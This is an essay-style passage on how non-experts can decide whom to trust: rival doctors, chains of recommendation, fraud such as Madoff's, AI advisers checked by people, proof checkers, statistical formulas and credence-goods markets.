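Levy's point that a good debater can outshine an expert may now apply to AI systems too. In a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

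People could already hire a fluent debater, but software can supply persuasive skill to far more people at once. The study doesn't show that AI systems can persuade without knowledge of the subject, because they may be persuasive partly because they can recall many relevant facts. A donation is also evidence that an appeal worked, but not that its claims were true. If a system could argue equally well for surgery and for radiation, a patient who found its case for surgery convincing would have learned little about which treatment was better for him.

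### Status and experience

People who distrust a smooth talker may look for seniority instead. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman et al., 2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts tended to agree about who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly.

This finding is some evidence against Socrates' view that one doctor can recognise another, although these experts were going by what they knew of each other rather than checking each other's answers. Asking around the hospital for the most respected specialist probably won't help a patient much either. But because everyone being ranked was already an expert, the study doesn't show whether qualifications distinguish doctors from people with no medical training. A degree may be good evidence that someone meets a basic standard even if further honours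 add little.

### Judging an AI adviser

AI systems can sound confident and fluent on almost any subject, and they have no degree or career to look up. In 2024, Chen and Leitch studied how 14 graduate students in human-computer interaction at an American university decided when to trust them (*Evaluating Machine Expertise*, 2025). They surveyed each student three times, interviewed each for an hour, and collected records of ten students' conversations with the systems.

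The students trusted the systems more when they could check the results themselves. They were fairly comfortable with code because they could run it and see whether it worked. They were warier of explanations of difficult academic texts, and one student said she "just couldn't trust it" with them. This seems sensible and resembles Nguyen's distinction between obvious and subtle fields. But code that runs can still give wrong results, just as new brake pads can work even if the old ones didn't need replacing.

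Pride in their work also influenced what people delegated. Designers kept the creative work and handed over coding, while programmers wanted to know that they could solve a problem alone before asking an AI system. People who delegate like this keep the tasks they are best able to check and hand over those where they are more likely to miss a mistake.

One student read an answer in English to learn the original terms, then used the Chinese version as a "double-check". This may well have helped her understand the answer, but it was probably a weak check on whether the answer was true, because a system that has learned something false may repeat it in both languages. In the terms of the last section, the two answers are not conditionally independent.

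The study included only 14 students, all studying technology, so we can't infer from it how common these habits are. It also didn't measure whether the students' trust in the systems was warranted. Alysandratos and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, which found that people couldn't verify the quality of algorithms meant to help them make decisions. If that holds more widely, people who can't test an AI adviser will probably judge it by whether it agrees with them and how sure it sounds, as they do with human advisers.

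### Which feedback helps

People seem to put too much weight on both of these signs. Most of all, they neglect how often they are right about the subject themselves, which determines whether an adviser's agreement with them should raise or lower their trust in him.

Feedback about their own performance helps people somewhat. In the economics experiment, some participants had agreed more often with the Populist than with the Expert, so choosing the adviser they agreed with more would have been a mistake. Only 17% of these participants picked the Expert when they didn't know their own score, compared with 39% when they did. Most of those who knew their score still chose wrongly, even though it was all the information they needed. Explaining how to use the score might have helped. The third group's results suggest that wounded pride wasn't the main obstacle, since people did no better when the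 mistakes were a stranger's.

Feedback about the adviser's mistakes is easier to use because people already seem to know how to interpret it. They can stop trusting someone who was confident but wrong without calculating anything. Getting them to look at the adviser's record is difficult, especially when the adviser is confident, so showing it to them before they meet the adviser would probably help.

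The man with two doctors will get neither kind of feedback about his main question. But before he chooses the urologist, he can ask himself whether he finds her more convincing because he wanted the cancer cut out before he met her.

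## Trusting a person one cannot check

According to P1, a delegator who finds a good delegate without good reason to think them reliable has only been lucky. The philosopher John Hardwig nevertheless thinks people gain much of their knowledge this way. He argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) and *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientists, like patients, constantly depend on people they can't check.

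One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. Nobody could have done all the work alone, and many of the authors couldn't have checked their colleagues' parts. If people could know only what they had the evidence for themselves, no author would know the paper's main result. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things on evidence that only others hold, or only the group as a whole knows the result. Each author also depends on the others' characters. They have to be truthful, competent, careful and honest with themselves about where their knowledge ends.

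A layperson is even further from the evidence, so Hardwig calls the layperson's trust in experts blind. It follows, Levy argues, that someone who trusts the right experts gains knowledge from them but was lucky to trust them, because he had no good reason to prefer them to their rivals.

Whether Hardwig's view refutes P1 depends on what counts as luck. Suppose 95 of the 100 doctors in one town are competent because licensing is strict, while only 30 of the 100 in another town are. A newcomer who has no evidence about any of the doctors and believes the first one he meets will usually do well in the strict town and badly in the other. His habit would keep working for as long as he lived in the strict town, so his success there isn't luck in the way that winning a coin toss is. In that sense P1 is false. But he was lucky to move to that town, and his habit won't help him if two of its doctors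 disagree.

### A speaker's word as a reason

The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley deny that trust needs prior evidence. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) describes their view as being that people are entitled to accept what someone asserts unless they have a reason to doubt it. Foley argues that it is inconsistent to trust oneself and give others no credit. He reasons that everyone relies on their own memory and reasoning without first proving them reliable, that other people's minds work in much the same way, and that most of anyone's opinions came from other people.

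A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station seems justified in trusting the answer if he has no reason to doubt it. Douven and Kriegeskorte argue that people who seek expert advice usually need more than a lack of reasons for doubt before they follow it. A man deciding whether to have an organ removed has more to lose than a visitor who takes a wrong turning.

Goldman instead replies that even if a speaker's word is always some reason to believe, two experts who contradict each other give equal reasons for opposite conclusions. Suppose the man with two doctors assumes by default that each is right 80% of the time. The urologist's advice multiplies by 4 the odds that surgery is better for him, and the radiation oncologist's divides them by 4, so the odds end up unchanged. To break the tie, he needs evidence about the doctors themselves that gives him reason to trust one more than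 the other.

Default trust still helps him where the doctors agree. Both tell him that the cancer is confined to the prostate, and he has no reason to doubt it. He can accept this on their word and look for further evidence only on what they disagree about.

### Extending trust

Levy agrees with Hardwig that trust comes first, though he doesn't think it is groundless. People notice when a speaker seems incompetent or has a motive to mislead, but Levy thinks they use such signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who trusts scientific journals will trust what the journals publish. Distrust spreads the same way, from a company to the scientists it pays.

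Levy compares viewers of Fox News with readers of the *New York Times*. Hardly any of them look up experts' credentials. They go by small cues, such as a caption giving the expert's university, and trust the channel or newspaper to have chosen well. Levy thinks this is rational for both audiences, because these outlets typically choose experts whom their audience would trust after looking into them.

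Trust can also help people deal with objections they can't assess. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that laypeople are justified in trusting experts only if they see the experts answer even poor objections. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that people who can't judge the objections can't judge the answers either. He thinks they can instead reason that if an objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. Levy's reasoning is like Goldberg's about the meteor. It works only if the layperson is justified in believing that experts take up serious objections and change their minds when they should, and that he would hear about it if they did.

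The last condition limits the method to large claims. Scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. Levy says he couldn't dismiss a video claiming that the true range was 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, because no newspaper would report such a small correction. He could dismiss one claiming that carbon dioxide had no effect on the climate, because if scientists had changed their minds about that, it would be on every front page.

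Levy admits that this reasoning works only for people whose experts are reliable. A person may use it to dismiss poor objections to good science or good objections to bad science, and may be unable to tell which they are doing.

### The charge of scepticism

Vu Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer argued that Levy is committed to "radical skepticism" about whether novices can gain knowledge from experts, a complaint that this admission invites. Their paper appeared in *Erkenntnis*, the philosophy journal that had published Levy's original paper. A critique of Levy's paper listed on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, objects to his treating novices who rely on general criteria as if they were committing some kind of fallacy.

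Levy replied in *Knowledge about skepticism* (June 2026) that his critics had misread him. He thinks novices can gain knowledge from experts and be rationally justified in what they believe. He doubts only that Goldman's criteria ground this knowledge, because he thinks people can use the criteria only by relying on trust they already have.

Levy seems right about what his paper claimed. It even accepted that people who apply the criteria may reasonably hope to gain knowledge. Levy can tell the man with two doctors that he will know which treatment is better if he trusts the right doctor and has trusted well up to now. But the man wants to find out whether he has trusted well, and Levy has little to offer him on that. So the complaint has some force as a point about whether novices can tell when they have knowledge, even though "radical skepticism" is the wrong name for it.

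### When the starting trust is misplaced

Imagine a woman with breast cancer who grew up in a family that got its medical advice from an alternative health magazine. She does everything Goldman recommends. She looks up the magazine's experts and finds that they hold diplomas from institutes the magazine has praised for years. They agree with one another and say that oncologists oppose them because hospitals earn money from chemotherapy. She reasons that if their critics had a good point, the magazine would have covered it.

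On Levy's account, more careful checking wouldn't help the woman. He writes that people who trust badly have typically extended their trust from unreliable sources to a new case, rather than failed to check credentials or funding. Levy's *Response to Commentators* defends the broader view that people form and keep bad beliefs in largely rational ways. If so, teaching her to reason better might only make her more confident in the magazine.

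Levy's advice to people like her is to trust well, and he concedes that this may not be very useful. His main proposal is for society as a whole. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to guarantee quality and credit. He wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He worries about how much power this could give to whoever runs it. Another difficulty is that the people who decide which sources are reliable must already have trusted well themselves.

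But Levy makes the woman's position look more hopeless than it probably is, because few people trust only one source. She may also trust her sister, who is a nurse, and a pharmacist who once warned her that two of her medicines were dangerous together. If both tell her that the magazine is wrong about chemotherapy, she can notice that sources she trusts disagree, even without medical knowledge. She might respond by trusting her sister less, but she now has a reason to question the magazine, and she didn't have to trust a stranger to get it. Levy himself says elsewhere that novices shouldn't trust apparent experts unthinkingly.

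### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

Someone who has found a person to trust still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Grundmann's view that a layperson should defer regardless of his other reasons is a version of preemption, the idea that an authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons about the question rather than adding to them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief.

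A calculation shows the appeal of always deferring to an expert. Suppose a doctor is right about yes/no questions 90% of the time, and her patient's hunches are right 60% of the time. If he always follows her, he will be right 90% of the time. If he goes with his hunch on one question in five, chosen at random, he will be right 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6).

Lackey thinks he should weigh the doctor's opinion along with his other evidence, but if he does this correctly, he will rarely act differently than he would under preemption. Suppose he starts with even odds, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9, his hunch has a ratio of 1.5, and the two are conditionally independent. He should then be about 93% confident in her answer if his hunch agrees with it and about 86% if it doesn't. Under preemption he would be 90% confident either way, so he follows her in every case and only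 his confidence changes. In practice, preemption protects people who give their own opinions too much weight, as most participants in the economics experiment did.

The two views lead to different conclusions when the patient has a strong reason of his own. Suppose the doctor tells him to take ten tablets a day, and the leaflet in the box gives a maximum of four. He would be foolish to ignore the leaflet. A defender of preemption can say that the leaflet is evidence that the doctor has made a mistake, so she isn't an authority on this dose. That seems reasonable, but the patient then has to keep using his own reasons to check whether she is still an authority.

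The philosopher Arnon Keren discusses this tension in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025). He assumes that preemption is correct and asks whether laypeople can tell when an expert has authority, which he thinks is a different question from whether they can recognise an expert. Expertise covers a whole field, but authority depends on whether the expert's belief about the particular question is well founded. If a urologist misread the man's scan, she is still an expert on prostate cancer, but she has no authority on whether his cancer has spread.

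Most of the signs in Goldman's list concern the expert in general, so they are only indirect evidence of authority. The patient can ask narrower questions, such as whether the urologist looked at the scan herself or only read the report. He also depends on her to say when she isn't sure, which makes Hardwig's requirement that experts be honest with themselves especially important. A surgeon who is often uncertain and says so may be a safer guide than a slightly better one who never admits uncertainty.

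### Recommendations between acquaintances

People often find someone to trust by asking those they already know. The man with two doctors might ask his sister. She asks a friend who is a nurse, and the nurse asks an anaesthetist who has watched both of the hospital's prostate surgeons operate for years. The anaesthetist can judge the surgeons' work, so nobody else in the chain has to. The sister needs to know only whether her friend is sensible, and the nurse whether the anaesthetist is. P4 is right that each of these recommendations is a delegation, but each person is judging someone they know well.

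Such chains become less reliable as they get longer. Suppose a recommendation passes through several people, each link is right 90% of the time, and a single failure breaks the chain. The chance that the chain holds is 81% with two links, about 59% with five (0.9 to the power of 5), and 35% with ten.

The harm a broken chain does depends on where it leads. If it leaves the man choosing at random between two surgeons, a five-link chain that holds 59% of the time still gets him the better one about 80% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5). He is much worse off if broken chains tend to lead to people who seek out trusting customers.

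He could collect several recommendations. At least one of two separate five-link chains will hold about 83% of the time, though if they lead to different surgeons he can't tell which chain has broken. The chains may also share a link. If every recommendation he hears can be traced to the same anaesthetist, and she is right 90% of the time, the chance that any chain holds is at most 90%, even if he hears a hundred recommendations and feels as if the whole town agrees.

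### Fraud among friends

Trusting a person one cannot check can go badly wrong, as it did for clients of the financier Bernard Madoff. Until his arrest in December 2008, he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Many of his clients came to him through friends, country clubs and Jewish charities. Their account statements showed a total of about $65 billion, but almost none of the trades listed had taken place.

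Most of the people who recommended Madoff were honest, and many had put their own savings in his fund. Their friends were right to trust their good faith, which is what friends can best judge in one another, but good faith doesn't show that someone has examined an investment manager's accounts. Every chain of recommendations ended at Madoff, so his fraud made them all wrong at once.

His clients also thought they had seen results, because for years those who asked for their money back received it. They could see that the cheque had cleared but not that the money came from other clients, and each satisfied client gave the next one a reason to invest.

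Personal trust does catch some cheats. In a small community, someone who overcharges his neighbours soon gets a bad reputation, and the prospect of one deters others. Personal trust is much worse at catching a person who treats everyone well for decades because his fraud depends on it. Closeness can even protect him, since asking a friend for proof feels like an insult. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst at a rival firm, concluded from Madoff's reported returns that they had to be fake, and he warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly from 2000 onwards. The Commission failed to act on his warnings, so relying on an official body did not guarantee safety either.

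### How a community could find its experts

A community can also learn whom to trust without recommendations. Douven and Kriegeskorte show how, using a computer model based on the judgements of 376 Americans. These people had estimated how likely each of 1,200 general knowledge claims was to be true, and half of the claims were true. The model represented each person as an "agent" that always gave that person's answers.

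Each agent starts with an urn that holds one ball for every agent, including itself. In each round it picks a claim at random and draws a ball to decide whom to consult. The truth of the claim is then revealed, and the two agents' estimates are compared by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. For a true claim, an estimate of 80% scores 0.04 and an estimate of 30% scores 0.49. If the consulted agent did better, the first agent adds a ball with that agent's name to its urn. Otherwise it adds a ball with its own name.

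In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often the others consulted an agent and how many claims that agent had judged correctly rose to about 0.81. In a second version, the agents pooled their urns each round and drew from the shared collection, which Douven and Kriegeskorte compare to a reputation. With pooling, the agents identified the best judges faster and more accurately.

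The agents also got better answers than they would have by relying on their own judgement, though this advantage was largest early on. Sometimes a poor judge beats a better one on a single claim by luck, and the ball he earns for it stays in the urn.

Douven and Kriegeskorte emphasise that no agent trusts blindly or reasons about anyone's track record. This is true of the agents' reasoning, but the urn works as a running count of who has done well. More importantly, the agents see the right answer after every consultation. They are like someone who can watch axes hit or miss a target, and P3 was already false for such people. The man with two doctors will never get this kind of feedback.

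The agents can't deceive one another either, whereas Madoff's clients rewarded him for results he had invented. Where nobody learns the right answer, people may reward whoever agrees with them. Douven and Kriegeskorte didn't model this, but a shared reputation would then probably spread popular mistakes as efficiently as it spreads good judgement in their model. They say they aim only to describe how trust can arise, and that whether it is justified is a separate question.

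### AI systems and the people who check them

An AI system could take the place of the friend or the doctor. To trust it rather than just rely on it, a patient would have to count on its good faith. If it recommends the wrong treatment because its developers trained it on poor data, he can complain about the developers. It is much less clear that the system has betrayed him, because it may have had no good faith to violate.

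An epistemic authority may not need good faith, however. If preemption is justified because the authority is more likely to be right, a sufficiently reliable AI system might qualify. One objection is that an authority tells people what it believes, and an AI system may have no beliefs. Philosophers still disagree about this. Rico Hauswald assessed the arguments for and against counting AI systems as epistemic authorities in a 2025 article, and has since replied to a critic of the article in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal.

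For a delegator, Keren's distinction between expertise and authority may matter more than the definition. A system that answers most medical questions correctly can still get the delegator's question wrong. If it sounds equally fluent either way, he can't tell when to stop deferring to it.

One solution is to have a trusted person check the system's answers first. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a lecturer used an AI tool to turn the course documents into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A teaching assistant who taught the students' tutorials checked everything against the course documents and had sections redone if they were vague or didn't fit the course. The students received the materials with a label that gave her name and the words "AI-generated and academically verified".

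After the exam, a research assistant interviewed 36 students or collected their feedback. Several had expected the AI tool to make things up, and said the label had persuaded them to take the materials seriously. They trusted the teaching assistant. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Another noticed the name of someone she had spoken to in tutorials. The label didn't stop everyone from thinking critically, and one student said it had made him more critical, because he could ask deeper questions once he no longer had to wonder whether the basics were right.

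These comments come from the research assistant's notes, not from recordings, and Dang and Nguyen use them only to illustrate how the label might work. The exam results are also hard to interpret. Only the second half of the course had the new materials. Marks on that half were 0.7 out of 50 higher than the previous year's, while marks on the other half were 1.6 lower, a relative gain of about 2.3 marks that came mostly from the weakest students. But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the gain may have come from having podcasts and quizzes rather than from the checking. Students may also have moved revision time from one half to the other.

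Still, the arrangement made sense for the students. They couldn't easily check the podcasts and had never met anyone who could vouch for the AI tool, but they had met the teaching assistant, who knew enough economics to catch the tool's mistakes. She estimated that producing and checking each week's materials took about 30 minutes. Dang and Nguyen doubt that the name of an unknown checker would have reassured students as much. They also warn that the label could stay on the materials after the checking became careless, for example because the university was producing far more of them. They recommend keeping a record of who checked what, and when, because students who trusted the teaching assistant might otherwise never notice if she no longer had time to listen to the podcasts.

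## Relying on a procedure instead of a person

The economics students trusted the label because they knew the teaching assistant whose name was on it. If she had left, they would have had no reason to think her successor checked as carefully. People can avoid this dependence by relying on an impersonal process, a rule, institution or mechanism that works the same way whoever operates it.

A hospital might, for example, use a scoring rule instead of a urologist's judgement to choose between surgery and radiation. The hospital can publish the rule, which it can't do with the urologist's judgement. Outsiders can then inspect it in parts, with a statistician checking the weights and an oncologist checking whether tumour grade belongs in it. Researchers can also run the rule twice on the same patient, changing only his age, to see what difference age makes. This wouldn't work as well with a urologist,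 because she would remember her first answer. And as long as the hospital keeps the rule fixed, evidence of how it performed last year still applies, whereas a urologist may have learnt a new technique or become careless since then.

Few processes have all these advantages. A jury reaches its verdict in private and then disbands, so nobody can give the same jury a slightly different case.

### Why institutions adopt rules

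An institution may adopt such a rule because people have stopped taking its word, rather than because the rule gives better answers. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter describes how engineers at the US Army Corps of Engineers reluctantly adopted cost-benefit analysis for this reason. The method adds up a project's expected costs and benefits in money and compares the totals. According to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's economic figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Its engineers had their own ideas about where canals and dams belonged, and they settled the rest by negotiating with politicians.

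The Corps began building far more in the 1930s, and by about 1940 powerful opponents such as utility companies and railways were bitterly disputing its figures. The engineers answered that it was all a matter of calculation. Their opponents then held them to this in public hearings and lawsuits, so the engineers had to turn their makeshift calculations into formal methods. Porter concludes that the story is more about distrust than trust.

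Porter (1996) argues more generally in *Culture of Objectivity* that private, unwritten knowledge works best in tight-knit groups, while large audiences need explicit and impersonal reasoning. An anaesthetist can tell her friends which surgeon is better even if she can't explain how she knows, but a health ministry needs figures to tell a whole country. People can therefore depart from a rule only if others already trust them. In an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so.

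If this history is typical, an institution's use of a rule is evidence that somebody doubted its judgement, but only weak evidence that the rule is accurate. Officials can avoid a charge of favouritism by following a rule and still choose the wrong dam. But outsiders can often check whether someone has followed a published rule, even when they can't judge the rule's merits. A railway company could hardly show that an engineer had poor judgement, but it could show that he had counted the same benefit twice.

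People still had to judge experts even when they had numbers. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that when the railways opposed a waterway, the two sides came to argue more about the quality of the expert witnesses than about the details of the calculations.

### Who guards the guardians

Somebody has to design a rule, operate it and interpret its results, and a novice may be unable to judge any of these people. For example, even a perfect scoring rule can select the wrong treatment if a nurse enters the wrong tumour grade, whether by mistake or because a surgeon who is short of patients bribed her.

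*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) discusses the people who operate rules. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless for a husband to put his wife under guard because he couldn't trust the guards. If every guard needs a guard, enforcement seems to require an infinite number of guards.

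Economists sometimes claim that well-designed rules enforce themselves, meaning that they produce a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Hurwicz objects that this covers only the moves that the rules allow. In what he calls the true game, players can also break the rules, and enforcement succeeds only if breaking them is less attractive than keeping them.

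Suppose a surgeon offers the nurse £500 to enter a false grade, and the nurse would lose £20,000 if an auditor caught her. If auditors recheck one record in twenty, her expected loss is £1,000 and the bribe isn't worth taking. If they recheck one in fifty, her expected loss falls to £400 and the bribe is worth taking. The hospital's rule is the same in both cases, but patients are safe only if the auditors do their job, so someone has to check the auditors too.

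Hurwicz thinks the chain of guards often ends quite soon. Sometimes a physical device enforces the rule, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, are honest and have enough power to discipline the people below them. Voters can dismiss an elected supervisor, which gives the supervisor a reason to control their staff. Ambition can also give officials a reason to act. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials organised a sting that also advanced their own careers. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle.

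The circle works only if being watched keeps each guard honest, as Hurwicz assumes. If all three can agree to split the treasure, the circle is no better than quacks who recommend one another. Voters are more useful, but only against failures they can see. They will notice if nobody collects the rubbish, but probably not if a regulator approves a drug that does slightly more harm than good.

These remedies also address only whether people follow a rule. An honest nurse can apply a bad scoring rule perfectly. Still, it is much easier to find out whether a rule is bad when people apply it honestly, because researchers can then learn something about the rule itself from the patients' results.

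### Finding experts and justifying their rule

Unlike the man with two doctors, a government that lets experts write its rules is choosing for everyone, which raises a problem of legitimacy that the regress argument doesn't mention. The philosopher David Estlund discusses both problems in *Making truth safe for democracy*, under the question "Who will know the knowers?" He examines the view that people who know what society ought to do should rule it. He is willing to grant that there are truths about what society ought to do, that a few people know them better than others, and that this is a strong reason to give those few power. But he denies that enough other people could recognise these people to make their rule legitimate.

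Part of his case resembles the regress argument. A driver can judge a mechanic by whether the car runs smoothly, because everyone agrees that it should. Citizens can see that a politician is good at cutting taxes, but they disagree about whether she should, so they can't use her success to judge her on the question that matters most.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund claims only that whoever the supposed expert is, some reasonable people could doubt her, not that nobody can recognise political wisdom. He adds the moral premise that reasonable people are owed reasons they can accept for the power others have over them. He therefore objects to a ruler whose only claim to power is her expertise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose 70% of citizens have correctly identified a wise economist, and the other 30% have reasonable doubts. If she takes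 power, the minority will have to obey her without a reason they can accept.

A solution to one of these problems may not solve the other. Everyone might accept a lottery as a fair way to choose between two policies without thinking that it finds the better one. Any delegator needs a way to find good answers, but only those who decide for other people also need one that others can accept. Even for them, Estlund's argument may not settle the matter, because *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a published critique, argues that it doesn't rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable.

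Majority voting can produce a reliable judgement without anyone having to identify an expert, but it can also make errors more likely. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge a yes/no question independently, and are on average even slightly better than chance, the majority in a large group is very likely to be right. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,000 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98%. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, however, a majority of 10,000 is right about 2% of the time.

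Estlund points out that we can't tell whether voters are right more than half the time unless we already know the right answers. Voting can do badly, as in the economics experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues, where the most popular answer was right on only four questions out of ten. Estlund adds that if we knew enough about voters to be sure the theorem applied, we would probably also know which of them were more competent. Letting only those people vote could then improve the result, but it would return us to rule by an elite.

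### When checking is easier than doing

Two sisters who share a cake by "I cut, you choose" need almost no trust in each other. The one who cuts can guarantee herself what she considers half by making two pieces she likes equally. The one who chooses gets what she considers at least half, because she takes the piece she prefers. Each can see whether the other has followed the rule, and neither has to rely on the other's honesty.

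This works because each sister is the best judge of what she wants, but it can fail when judging the value of the pieces takes expertise. Suppose two brothers inherit a stamp collection worth £1,000, and only one of them knows about stamps. If the expert divides it, he can put £900 worth of stamps in a small, dull pile and tempt his brother with a handsome one worth £100. If the novice divides it, the expert will take the more valuable pile.

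The novice can protect himself by letting the expert divide the collection into two piles and then tossing a coin for them. He will get £500 worth of stamps on average, however the expert divides them, so the expert gains nothing on average by disguising their value. The novice can use this procedure without knowing anything about stamps, because he only has to understand the coin toss.

Tossing a coin won't help the man with two doctors, because he needs the right answer rather than a fair share. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do, whether or not they trust the person who suggested them.

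A claim tends to be easy to check when a single example can prove it, and hard to check when the claim is that nothing better exists. A driver can confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 100 miles by adding up the distances. To confirm that it is the shortest possible route, she would have to rule out all the others or follow a mathematical argument that does so. Medical advice is usually hard to check in this way, because "surgery is better for you" compares a result the patient will see with one he never will.

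A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, but learning to read one can take years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an AI model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A non-expert can instead rely on a proof checker. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects an invalid step whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote it.

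The user still has to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for specialists to read in full, and people have written independent checkers to compare it with. A more serious problem is that the formal statement may not mean what its author says it means. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. The mistake is easy to spot here, but in a research paper with dozens of technical definitions, a mistaken assumption could make a theorem just as empty, and perhaps only a specialist would notice. Specialists therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the whole proof.

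In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that all ten results had Lean proofs with no step left unproved.

Someone who knows no mathematics still needs a specialist to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express, but the specialist doesn't have to check every argument in the 249 pages. The non-expert will probably have to take somebody's word that the proof checker, Lean, accepted the proofs, but lying about this would be risky because anyone with a computer could rerun the check.

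### Formulas and expert judgement

Unlike a cake recipe or a proof, a statistical formula depends on a supply of past cases with known outcomes. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time.

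*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with predictions made by a fixed procedure, such as a statistical formula. The procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a large advantage. One likely reason for the procedures' higher average accuracy is that people are good at noticing relevant facts but weigh them inconsistently.

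A later review of medical predictions, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable to formulas. It covers 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models. Most measured discrimination, which is the chance that a patient who goes on to have the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models had a median score of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference.

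The models did better on calibration. When risk estimates are well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Calibration may matter more to a patient than ranking, because a doctor who tells every patient double their real risk can still rank them perfectly but may frighten some of them into operations they don't need. However, only four studies compared calibration, and Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias. The review is therefore better evidence that formulas don't always outperform doctors than that doctors are just as good.

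A novice can judge a formula by how often it has been right about people like him, even if he doesn't understand why it works. But the record has to concern the outcome he cares about. A formula that accurately predicts which men will be alive in ten years doesn't show whether a patient would be happier with the side effects of surgery or of radiation.

Somebody also has to decide when to ignore the formula. In a famous example of Meehl's, a formula correctly predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has broken his leg. It would be silly to stick to the formula. But an expert who may overrule it whenever a case seems special will probably do so too often, and the non-expert is then relying on the expert's judgement again.

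### Paying for what one cannot judge

In many markets, no one learns the outcomes that a formula would need. The economists Darby and Karni (1973) pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* that buyers can't evaluate some qualities of a product even after using it. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether the appendix was diseased or healthy. Economists now call such products credence goods.

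*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways a seller can exploit this. Suppose a car has either a minor fault, which costs the garage £50 to repair, or a major one, which costs £200. The major repair fixes either fault. The garage overtreats if it does the major repair on a minor fault, and undertreats if it does the minor repair on a major fault. It overcharges if it does the minor repair and bills the driver for the major one.

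Liability means the garage must do a repair that fixes the fault, which prevents undertreatment. Verifiability means the driver can see which repair the garage did, for example because it hands over the old parts, which prevents overcharging. Neither directly forbids overtreatment, but in theory each can remove the motive for it.

With verifiability, the garage's honesty depends on its prices. If it charges £100 for the minor repair and £250 for the major one, it earns £50 either way and has no financial reason to be dishonest. If it charges £100 and £400, it earns £150 more from the major repair, and drivers should expect it to recommend that one. With liability alone, the garage will bill every driver for the major repair but do only the work each car needs, because it can charge for the extra work without doing it. A driver with a minor fault gets the right repair but pays too much.

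Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested these predictions in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a laboratory experiment with 936 participants who played sellers and customers. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little or none, and letting sellers build a reputation also did little. Competition lowered prices and increased sales, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

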